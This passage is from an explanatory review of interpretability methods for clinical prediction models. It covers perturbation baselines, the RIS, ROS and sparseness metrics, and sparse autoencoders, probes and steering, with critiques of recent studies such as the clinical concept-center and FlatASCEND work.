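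A prediction may change after a deletion because the model lost information it was using, or because it reacts erratically to incomplete records unlike those in its training data. Retraining it on incomplete records would help with the second problem, but the test would then evaluate a different model.

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of removing a measurement, using five networks that predict death, readmission or a long stay from 48 hours of intensive-care data. The table applies each method to the invented patient's troponin of 0.42, assuming a second test a few hours later gave 0.38.

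| Method | What the model receives | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No troponin entry | The effect of the result and of the test having taken place |
| Median | The median troponin in the training data | The effect of this result compared with a typical one |
| Nearby value | 0.38, the patient's closest other troponin result | The effect of this particular reading |

Deleting a value is the method most likely to produce an unfamiliar record. Replacing the value with the median keeps the record complete but can contradict the other fields, for example by pairing a typical troponin level with a diagnosis of infarction. The median may also not be a healthy value, since staff mostly test troponin in patients with suspected heart damage.

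Yeo and colleagues use the nearby value for their main results because it gives the most realistic records. But if a patient's troponin stays high all day, swapping one high reading for another barely changes the prediction, so troponin looks unimportant. The method also needs repeated measurements, so it doesn't work for a table with one value per column.

These differences matter in medicine because a missing value carries information. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack, so a record without one suggests that nobody did. Deleting even a normal result could therefore lower the predicted risk. If the model relies on which tests staff ordered, only deletion can reveal this, because the other two methods leave the test in the record.

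The same choice affects the baseline for integrated gradients. Yeo and colleagues tried both an all-zero embedding, which represents a test that was not done, and a median value. They chose the median because every gradient method they tested scored better on faithfulness with it. But their main test changes the values of measurements without removing any, so it may favour a baseline that does the same. The result does not show that the networks ignored which tests were done.

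### Relative stability

Stability tests change the record slightly and check whether the explanation changes much. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews several definitions of stability. One requires similar explanations for similar cases. Another requires that an explanation barely change when only unimportant fields vary, which assumes the unimportant fields are already known.

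The usual formulas come from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. An earlier measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divided the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues replaced both with percentage changes, so that methods with different scales could be compared. If e_x is the list of scores for input x, and x′ is a slightly altered input, relative input stability (RIS) is

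$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The double bars denote a norm, which combines the changes in all the entries into one number. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. The maximum selects the worst case among altered inputs that keep the same predicted class. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability.

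Relative output stability (ROS) has the same numerator but divides by the change in the model's output:

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|h(x) - h(x')\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

Here h is the logit, the raw output before the model converts it to a probability. Suppose troponin rises from 0.42 to 0.43 (2.4%) and the predicted risk rises from 0.600 to 0.606, a change of 0.025 in the logit. If troponin's Shapley value rises from 0.297 to 0.303 (2.0%) and the other scores stay the same, RIS is about 0.85 and ROS is about 0.81.

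Agarwal and colleagues added ROS because an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. In one of their examples, small changes to the input leave the predicted class the same but produce very different activations. An explanation that reflected that difference would score worse on RIS. A third measure, relative representation stability, divides by the change in activations instead.

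One study tested six attribution methods and a set of random scores on three datasets, covering credit, bail and income, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 test cases. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures that account for the model's behaviour. However, averaging over noise would probably make the scores more stable whether or not they were accurate.

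The formulas suit numerical columns better than serialized records. A researcher can add a little noise to a troponin value, but not to "The patient's sex is: male". Adding noise to the token embeddings instead produces vectors that don't correspond to any text. Dividing by the original score is also undefined when that score is zero, as it always is for the lowest-scoring field in *TabSHAP*.

### How software changes the numbers

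Quantus, an open-source library for evaluating explanations, uses the same formula for RIS. By default it takes the maximum over 200 noisy copies, sets ε_min to 0.000001 and returns no result if the predicted class changes. It treats lower values as better, and its documented formula has no logarithm.

OpenXAI, a public benchmark for explanations of models that use tabular data, reports both measures as logarithms and treats values closest to zero as best. A logarithm of zero means a ratio of 1, where the explanation changes as much as the input or output. The method with a logged RIS of −4.78 ranks last on one OpenXAI leaderboard but would rank first under the rule in Quantus.

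The constant ε_min matters when the output barely changes. If an explanation changes by 2% and the output doesn't change, ROS is 0.02 divided by 0.000001, or 20,000, with a natural logarithm of 9.9. DIDSR's *Source code for evaluator.consistency.RIS* sets the constant ten times higher. Using that value for ROS would reduce the result to 2,000.

This may explain some unusual values in the Alzheimer's study by Mamalakis and colleagues. With gradient times activation, they report an ROS of 16.9347 for healthy controls, and several other results round to the same number or differ only in the fourth decimal place. Each explanation has 512 scores. If every score changed by 100%, as it would if the second set of scores were all zero, the numerator would be the square root of 512, or about 22.63. Dividing by 0.000001 and taking the natural logarithm gives 16.9347. The match suggests that the study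 reports logarithms and that the output changed by no more than ε_min in these cases. If so, this ROS gives almost no information about how the explanations follow the model's output.

RIS and ROS are also closely related, so the best score on both is only slightly stronger evidence of a method's stability than the best score on one. For any one altered input, the denominators depend on the model and the data, not on the attribution method, so both measures rank the methods in the same order. Taking the maximum over many altered inputs can weaken this agreement, but it often remains strong. On one OpenXAI leaderboard, the logged ROS exceeds the logged RIS by 3.1 to 3.2 for five of the six methods.

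### Sparseness and the constant explanation

Sparseness measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few fields. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) measured it with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With the absolute scores sorted from smallest to largest, the index is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i - n - 1)\,|\phi_{(i)}|}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\phi_{(i)}|}$$

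Sparseness is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one field out of many has the entire score. For the three-field patient, sparseness is 0.27 for the Shapley values and 0.62 for *TabSHAP*'s scores, although both explain the same prediction by the same model. Part of the gap arises because *TabSHAP* shifts its lowest score to zero.

The 2018 paper used sparseness to compare ways of training a model while keeping the attribution method fixed. Sparseness does not work as a test of faithfulness, because calculating it does not involve the model. According to the documentation of Xplique, another evaluation library, the metric needs only the explanation. Quantus lists sparseness under complexity, separately from faithfulness.

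An explainer can do well on RIS, ROS and sparseness without using the model at all. Suppose it gives every patient the same scores, 0.98 for troponin and 0.01 each for age and creatinine. The scores never change, so RIS and ROS are both 0, the best possible values under the rule in Quantus. Sparseness is 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three fields. Yet the explainer would produce the same scores for a model that didn't use troponin. Stability is useful for comparing explanations that have already passed a faithfulness test, but it can't replace that test.

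*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability as how often the model's predicted class stays the same when up to r other fields are added to those an explanation selects. Suppose the hospital flags patients with a predicted risk above 0.25. Troponin alone gives 0.30, and adding either of the other fields keeps the patient above the threshold, so with r = 1 the stability rate is 100%. Creatinine alone gives 0.12. Adding age keeps the patient below the threshold, but adding troponin does not, so the prediction holds in two of three cases, counting the one with nothing added. The paper also shows an image for which LIME and SHAP select largely the same regions but have very different stability rates.

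### Tests with known answers

The simplest control is a random ranking. In the three-field example, the six possible orders have an average AOPC of 0.39, so the Shapley ranking's 0.45 is only 0.06 above chance. Random rankings do much worse with many more inputs. In tests by Yeo and colleagues, they scored between 0.002 and 0.007, while the best method for each network scored between 0.043 and 0.097. Some established methods did little better than chance. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, scored 0.009 on one network where random rankings scored 0.002.

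A near-random score can also mean that the software doesn't suit the data. Yeo and colleagues adapted three more methods, designed for regularly sampled measurements, to their irregular hospital records. All three scored close to random, and the team left them out of the main comparison because the adaptations might have caused those scores.

Randomization tests change the model instead of the ranking. One version replaces the trained weights with random numbers. If the explanations stay the same, they cannot have depended on what the model had learned. Another version shuffles the outcomes among patients before training, so the records no longer predict who died. If an explanation still ranks troponin first for the same reasons, it probably reflects the data or the method rather than a relationship the model learned.

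The constant explainer fails both tests, but one that outputs new random scores each time passes them. Passing therefore rules out only one kind of failure. Sparse autoencoder features need their own controls.

Researchers can use synthetic data to check explanations against a rule they chose. They might generate records in which death depends only on whether troponin exceeds 0.1, train a model on them, and see whether the explanations rank troponin first. They also need to confirm that the model learned this rule. If patients with high troponin also have high creatinine in the synthetic records, the model could rely on creatinine instead, and the test would mark a faithful explanation as wrong.

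Even when a benchmark has a known correct explanation, it is correct only for a particular question. For some of its tests, OpenXAI uses a logistic regression, which multiplies each field by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, and treats the coefficients as the correct explanation. On one leaderboard, plain gradients have a rank correlation of 1.00 with the coefficients, compared with 0.39 for gradient times input. The perfect score is almost guaranteed because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients. Gradient times input also depends on the patient's values, so it measures something different.

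OpenXAI also adds noise to the fields that each method ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. The two methods score nearly the same on this test, with 0.129 for plain gradients and 0.123 for gradient times input. The large gap in the first test therefore comes mostly from what OpenXAI counted as the right answer.

### Agreement with clinical knowledge

Some studies compare explanations with what doctors already know. Yeo and colleagues used SOFA, a standard score for organ failure, to mark which measurements indicated severe illness. They checked whether each method gave those measurements higher attribution scores than the rest. They call this clinical plausibility, and describe SOFA as a coarse proxy for clinical reasoning.

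Their results show why plausibility should be distinguished from faithfulness. WinIT, a method that removes measurements over windows of time, agreed most closely with SOFA on two of the five networks, with AUROCs of 0.611 and 0.621. On both networks, its AOPC was less than half that of the best method. A hospital that chose a method for its agreement with SOFA would have picked one that was poor at finding what those networks used.

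The same pattern appears outside medicine. *o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations for models that match social media posts with fact-checked claims, using 512 pairs in which people had marked the relevant words. Most methods scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, but plausibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.68. The tool recommends the method with the highest average of the two scores. It chose occlusion, which hides parts of the text, over Gradient SHAP, which had slightly higher faithfulness (0.967 against 0.963). When faithfulness scores are this close, the ranking depends mostly on plausibility.

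A low plausibility score may mean that the explanation is faithful to a flawed model. Suppose one ward records creatinine in µmol/L instead of mg/dL, so that 1.8 appears as 159. If patients on that ward rarely die, the model may learn to associate very large creatinine values with low risk. A faithful explanation would then show that a high creatinine value lowered the risk estimate. A doctor would find this absurd, and it could score poorly in a comparison with SOFA, but it is what an engineer would need to find the error.

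### Why no single score can settle the matter

Researchers have many faithfulness metrics, and their results often conflict. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts ten of them into a common notation. Four add up the scores of the deleted fields and test whether larger totals go with larger changes in the prediction. The other six use only how the scores rank the fields, as a deletion curve does.

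They then prove that these metrics can agree in principle. If a set of scores has the best possible correlation with the changes in the prediction for every choice of deletions, its ranking is also optimal on all six metrics that use only the order. The proof assumes that such scores exist, but none do for the three-field patient. Deleting creatinine lowers the risk by 0.20 and deleting age lowers it by 0.15, so creatinine must score higher than age. But deleting troponin and age together lowers it by 0.48, while deleting troponin and creatinine lowers it by 0.45, so age must score higher than creatinine.

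No explanation with one score per field can meet both conditions, however much computation or training it uses. The conflict comes from how the model combines fields, and clinical models are likely to contain many such combinations. An explainer trained to score well on one metric will inherit that metric's bias, and some learned explainers can raise their scores by encoding the prediction in their choice of fields. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore informative only to the extent that it specifies the deletions, replacement values and random baseline used.

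## How sparse autoencoders and other methods extract features

Attribution methods show which fields influenced a prediction. Finding out what concepts the model has formed from those fields requires looking at its activations, but a single activation rarely matches anything a doctor would recognise.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

A number in an activation is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In a clinical model, one number might rise for failing kidneys, weekend admissions and the word "denies". The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than an activation has numbers by using overlapping directions, one for each concept.

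An activation of two numbers can have only two directions at right angles, but it can have any number of directions that overlap. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, because activity along one also shows up as activity along the others. This does little harm if only a few concepts are present at once, and a space with hundreds of dimensions can fit thousands of directions that are almost at right angles. Each FlatASCEND activation has 384 numbers, so the model could represent far more than 384 clinical concepts.

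### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of feature values z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU changes negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

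$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature values times a constant λ, and it pushes most values to zero. The decoder's directions are usually fixed at length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions.

Suppose the model's activation for the invented patient is two numbers, (2, 1), and the dictionary has four directions. To keep the arithmetic simple, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero, and only one feature may be active.

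| Feature | Direction | Value | Reconstruction from this feature alone | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart damage | (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Kidney failure | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Heart and kidney trouble together | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |
| Healthy heart | (−1, 0) | −2, set to 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |

The SAE selects the combined feature because it has the highest value and the smallest error. The reconstruction no longer shows that the heart is in worse condition than the kidneys. "Healthy heart" needs its own direction because feature values cannot be negative.

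There are two perfect reconstructions with two active features. The first has values of 2 for heart damage and 1 for kidney failure, which add up to 3. The second has 1.41 for the combined feature and 1 for heart damage, which add up to 2.41. The L1 penalty therefore favours the second, even if the model stores the two conditions separately. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an argument that L1 training leads SAEs to learn common combinations instead of the model's own features. A small reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary contains the model's own features.

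### The main variants

The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage: training produces feature values that are too small, because lowering a feature's value always lowers the penalty. If only the combined feature is active and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at a value of 1.62 instead of 2.12, and the squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Several variants limit the number of active features in other ways.

- Gated SAEs decide which features are active in one calculation and set their values in another, so that the penalty on the choice doesn't shrink the values.
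- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. Values above it stay as they are, and the rest become zero. With thresholds of 1.5, the example would keep the values 2.12 and 2. The penalty counts active features whatever their size. Because a count has no useful gradient, training substitutes an approximate one.
- TopK SAEs keep the K highest values, as the example does with K = 1. BatchTopK shares one budget across a batch, so a complicated record can use more features than a simple one.
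- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries. A small group of features must rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes it, and so on. This encourages general features in the small group and specific ones in the rest.

An encoder must compute accurate values for the features it keeps, as well as choose which to keep. With K = 2, the example's encoder would keep the combined feature at 2.12 and heart damage at 2. These add up to (3.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 2.5, which is worse than the result with one feature because the overlap between the two is counted twice. A trained encoder learns to correct for overlap, but it applies the same formula to every activation, so it cannot correct perfectly for all of them.

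*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and found no basis for ranking sparse autoencoder variants by reconstruction alone. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU are mixed when researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the language model and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. Settings can matter more than the variant. In one experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of them with K = 20 but only 23.4% with K = 50.

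### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It receives the input of one component of the model, often the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and learns to predict that component's output y:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

An SAE feature describes something present at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder feature describes a step in the calculation. For example, a transcoder feature might become active when both troponin and creatinine are high, and add to a direction that later layers use to estimate risk. Transcoders are therefore useful for tracing how a model reaches an answer. But a transcoder only approximates the model component it imitates, and it can produce nearly the same output through a different calculation.

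### Training a dictionary

In a typical training run on medical text, O'Neill and colleagues put about 195,000 questions (some 50 million tokens) through two Gemma-2 models and recorded the activations at layer 20. Their dictionaries had between 16,384 and about a million features, of which 20 to 650 were active on average.

Researchers often train SAEs on a middle or later layer, because early activations stay close to the individual tokens and the last ones mostly prepare the output. Choosing the dictionary size is harder. A small dictionary covers only common patterns, and even a very large one can be incomplete. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model itself could list them all.

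Large dictionaries can also cause feature splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrower features, and feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one that also applies. For example, a "kidney disease" feature might stay inactive for patients on dialysis because a "dialysis" feature already covers them. An engineer who used the "kidney disease" feature to find patients with the condition would then miss some of the sickest.

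Some features never activate. These dead features waste capacity, so some training recipes add a loss term to revive them. Software also pads short records with blank tokens so that every record in a batch has the same length. Researchers should exclude the activations of these padding tokens from training, or the SAE may waste features on them. They should also exclude these activations from testing, because they are easy to reconstruct and inflate the average score.

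The training text also affects how well an SAE captures activations and which features it learns. SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues trained on medical text explained 15 to 20% more of the variance in activations than Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose SAEs for the same models. Their features included infectious mononucleosis and fractures of the femur, whereas examples from Gemma Scope included the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical text came mostly from exam questions, which differ greatly from serialized tables, so an SAE for patient records would probably need its own training data.

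### Labelling the features

Each feature in a trained SAE has a number and a direction but no name. To name a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) searched 2 million tokens of text and kept 15 excerpts per feature, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating one. Ten were the strongest examples, and five were chosen at random, with stronger activations more likely to be picked. O'Neill and colleagues sampled from each tenth of the activation range, because a feature's weak activations may mean something different from its strong ones.

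A language model then reads the excerpts and writes a short description of the feature. To give the description an automated interpretability score, another model uses it to predict which new excerpts will activate the feature.

A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity, but the feature may still have little clinical meaning. O'Neill and colleagues list a "lapse feature" among their clinically relevant ones, with a score of 0.97 out of 1. Its examples are a prolapsed mitral valve and a prolapsed uterus, which are different diseases whose names share a string of letters. A feature can also identify a concept accurately but have the wrong label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

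### Probes, mean differences and principal components

Several older methods find directions without a dictionary. A linear probe learns a weight for each number in the activation from labelled examples:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here p is the estimated probability that the concept is present, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

A difference-of-means direction requires only subtraction:

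$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{with}} - \bar{x}_{\text{without}}$$

If the model's average activation is (2, 1) for patients with heart damage and (0.5, 0.8) for other patients, the direction for heart damage is the difference, (1.5, 0.2). Adding a multiple of this direction to an activation, which is called steering, should push the model towards the concept of heart damage.

To find a concept activation vector, researchers train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples. The vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. They then measure how fast the model's output changes along that direction, which shows whether a small move towards a concept such as "heart damage" would raise the predicted risk.

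Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It first finds the direction in which activations vary most, then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Because its directions are all at right angles, PCA can't find overlapping directions or more directions than there are numbers in the activation. In the two-number example, it would return two directions, so it could not recover the four in the dictionary.

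Simple methods can do very well at steering a model towards a known concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed results from CLaS-Bench, a test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. The score, from 0 to 100, combines whether the model uses the right language and whether its answer is relevant. Difference of means on the raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 48.6 for a linear probe, 42.3 for difference of means on SAE features and 15.1 for PCA. Asking for the language in English scored 67.7. The SAE method had only five layers to choose from, so its low score may partly reflect a poor choice of layer.

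### Clinical concept centers in 11 open models

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) compared these tools on 8,617 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, which are free text, not tables. A professional coder had given each summary diagnosis codes, and the researchers used the main code to assign it to one of 17 broad disease chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They tested five Qwen and six Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, using half of the summaries to find directions and the other half to evaluate them.

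For each chapter, or broad disease category, the researchers looked for the single SAE feature that best separated its notes from the rest. At the best layer, these features had an average AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe using the whole activation reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the 11 models. One feature can therefore contain much of the information about a disease category, but the probe detects the category at least as well, and finding the feature requires labels, just as training the probe does.

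The researchers then tested which text activates the ten best features for each chapter. In the Qwen models, notes from that chapter activated all ten features, notes from a neighbouring chapter activated an average of 0.3 to 0.6 features, and sentences about sport or food activated almost none. These counts are hard to reconcile with the AUROCs, because a feature that was active in every note from its own chapter and in only 3 to 6% of other notes would have an AUROC of at least 0.94.

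Their "concept center" is a direction built from SAE features. It takes the difference between the average feature values inside and outside a chapter and passes it through the decoder:

$$v_C = W_{dec}\,(\bar{z}_{\text{in}} - \bar{z}_{\text{out}})$$

The decoder is linear, so this equals the difference between the average reconstructions of the two groups. It differs from the raw difference of means only by what the SAE did not reconstruct, but the two directions had different effects in steering. The researchers asked models to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options, added each direction to the activation of the last token, and measured the change in the probability of the correct letter.

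| Model | Strength of steering | Raw difference of means | SAE direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10 | +0.003 | +0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30 | −0.005 | +0.038 |
| II-Medical-8B | 30 | +0.025 | +0.030 |
| II-Medical-8B | 100 | +0.049 | +0.073 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10 | −0.029 | +0.009 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | −0.153 | −0.053 |

This is the opposite of the CLaS-Bench result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the SAE removes parts of the raw direction that correlate with a chapter but do not affect the model's calculation. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only three models, all from the Qwen family.

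A layer where a concept is easy to read may be a poor place to change it. Notes from different chapters were almost equally easy to separate at every depth, but steering the Qwen models worked best roughly 60 to 85% of the way through the layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering changed the correct letter's probability by 0.283 at some layers and by only 0.022 at others where the chapters were just as easy to separate.

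The paper describes the concept centers as causally used in all 11 models, but its evidence is uneven. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 0.04 to 0.08 in the Qwen models. In the Gemma models the gain was at most 0.02, and the confidence interval for two of them included zero. Subtracting the effect of random directions of the same size left no gain for Gemma-3-27B-it or MedGemma-4B-it.

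The classification task also has flaws. The notes include the discharge diagnosis, so the input often contains the answer. The prompt pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, it lists the codes for circulatory disease next to "Diseases of the Sense Organs". The chapter counts add up to 9,217 notes, not the stated 8,617.

Successful steering would not prove that a model normally uses a direction, even in a perfect task. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is the sum of the second and third numbers in its activation. Case A has the activation (2, 0, 1) and case B has (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the whole difference comes from the third number. Replacing B's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with A's changes B to (1, 1, 0) and raises its output to 1, the same as A's, although the third number hasn't changed.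 The edit has moved information from the first number, which the model ignores, into the second, which is normally inactive. Comparing a chapter's direction with random ones cannot rule out this kind of effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether clinicians prefer answers during which the relevant direction was more active. An orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared pairs of answers from one model to 38 questions about muscles and bones. They preferred the answer with higher activity in 55.7% of the 194 judgments that were not ties, which is close to chance. That share rose to 76% in the quarter of judgments with the largest differences in activity. The reported p-value of 0.0003 overstates the evidence because the significance test treats the judgments as independent, although both raters judged the same pairs and each question produced three pairs.

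### General tests of SAE features

The true features of an ordinary language model are unknown, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, four SAE variants each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same holds for clinical models, a dictionary could reconstruct activations well and still have no feature for most rare diseases.

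The same team trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts of each SAE at or near their random starting values. If the usual tests measure what an SAE has learned, these restricted SAEs should score much worse than fully trained ones.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
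| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions were only partly random, because the rest of each SAE was still trained. In one version, the directions could move until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, so a direction could reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was orthogonal to at the start. The results still show that good scores on these four tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

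Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) uses this control. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe its result more narrowly than the title does, as similar average scores for trained and random models in several of the settings tested. A likely reason is that even a random network keeps information about which token it received. A feature that responds to the word "troponin" is easy to label whether or not the model has learned what troponin means.

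Detecting known concepts is a practical test of SAEs against simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline made the front page. They trained probes on up to 128 SAE features and compared them with five standard methods on the raw activations, including logistic regression and XGBoost. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, then checked whether having SAE probes among the options improved the final result. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. Among eight SAE variants, newer ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

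The study also shows how a weak baseline can make SAEs look better. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Probes that used each feature's highest value across all tokens beat them on 19.6%, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use all the tokens too.

Some features also miss cases that they appear to cover. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detected "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French translations. Tian and colleagues tested many features by having a language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counting how often the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable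 from its real examples, close to the 83% for genuine examples.

Those 82 features are only 6% of the group, so most well-labelled features were reliable. However, the study excluded features that were too rare or that needed a long context, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 it sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Matryoshka SAEs showed the same decline, although they are designed to help with large dictionaries.

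Another test of an SAE is whether retraining it produces the same features. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points (seeds) learn substantially different features, and Sainsbury and colleagues found 21% agreement between seeds in a clinical model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report much better agreement between two dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835 between their chapter directions. But those directions are differences between average reconstructions, so any two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations well should agree on them, even if they have no features in common.

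### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept the negative results on probing and steering but argue that they test SAEs on the wrong kind of task, one where the researcher names a concept in advance and then detects it or acts on it. An SAE is at a disadvantage in such tasks because its reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation. They argue that SAEs are better at listing concepts that nobody thought to look for.

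One of their examples is a system some of them helped build, which looks for reasons why some news headlines attract more readers. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects features that predict readership, and labels them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model, and raters found them more helpful. In another example, researchers applied a method close to SAEs to a model writing a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". The researchers used interventions to confirm that the model was planning its rhyme.

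Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable feature matters less when SAEs are used for discovery, because once the feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This argument answers the findings on sensitivity well, but it works less well for claims about what a model computes internally, because labelling the data cannot show what the model uses, and interventions can mislead.

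Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, in which the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They then found the same flaw with a simpler method, logistic regression, by checking which tokens in a large body of text it scored highest. In another dataset, an SAE feature for ungrammatical sentences did better than logistic regression on examples with wrong labels. An SAE's dictionary also gives researchers many separate patterns to inspect, rather than the single direction they get from a probe.

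Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe for a known target and with simple activation directions for steering. They see a stronger case for an SAE when researchers want to explore many questions with the same set of features. An engineer who wants to know whether the hospital's model represents heart damage should therefore train a probe. An engineer who suspects that the model has learned some unknown habit of one ward could use an SAE to find candidates, then test them by changing the relevant fields in real records.

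## Features found in models of coded patient records

Researchers can check what a feature responds to more easily in a coded-record model than in a general language model. The vocabulary is small and every token has a fixed clinical meaning, so they can count the exact events that activate the feature.

Sainsbury and colleagues did this with FlatASCEND, which has 14.5 million parameters and predicts the next event in a patient's record and the time until it happens. They trained one copy on outpatient records from INSPECT and another on hospital records from MIMIC-IV. They recorded activations at ten points, from the input embeddings (layer 0) through the eight layers to the final normalised output (layer 9). At each point they trained a TopK SAE with 3,072 features, of which 16 could be active for any one token.

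### From single codes to clinical patterns

The features change greatly with depth. These figures are for INSPECT.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as laboratory results | 85.3% | 4.4% |

The layer 0 result is mainly a check that the method works. The model has not yet combined any events at that point, and INSPECT has only 220 token types, so the dictionary has ample room to give each token its own feature.

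Sainsbury and colleagues interpret the change as a progression from codes to clinical concepts. That is possible, but a polysemantic feature would also respond to many token types. The SAE is also less accurate at layer 6, where it explains 84.8% of the variance on INSPECT, compared with 100% at layer 0.

The paper describes layer 6 as the low point of a U-shaped curve in explained variance on both datasets, and it uses this layer for most of its later analysis. Its full results show the U shape only on INSPECT, where explained variance recovers slightly to 86.0% at layer 9. On MIMIC-IV, explained variance falls at every step, from 89.5% at layer 6 to 88.4% at layer 9.

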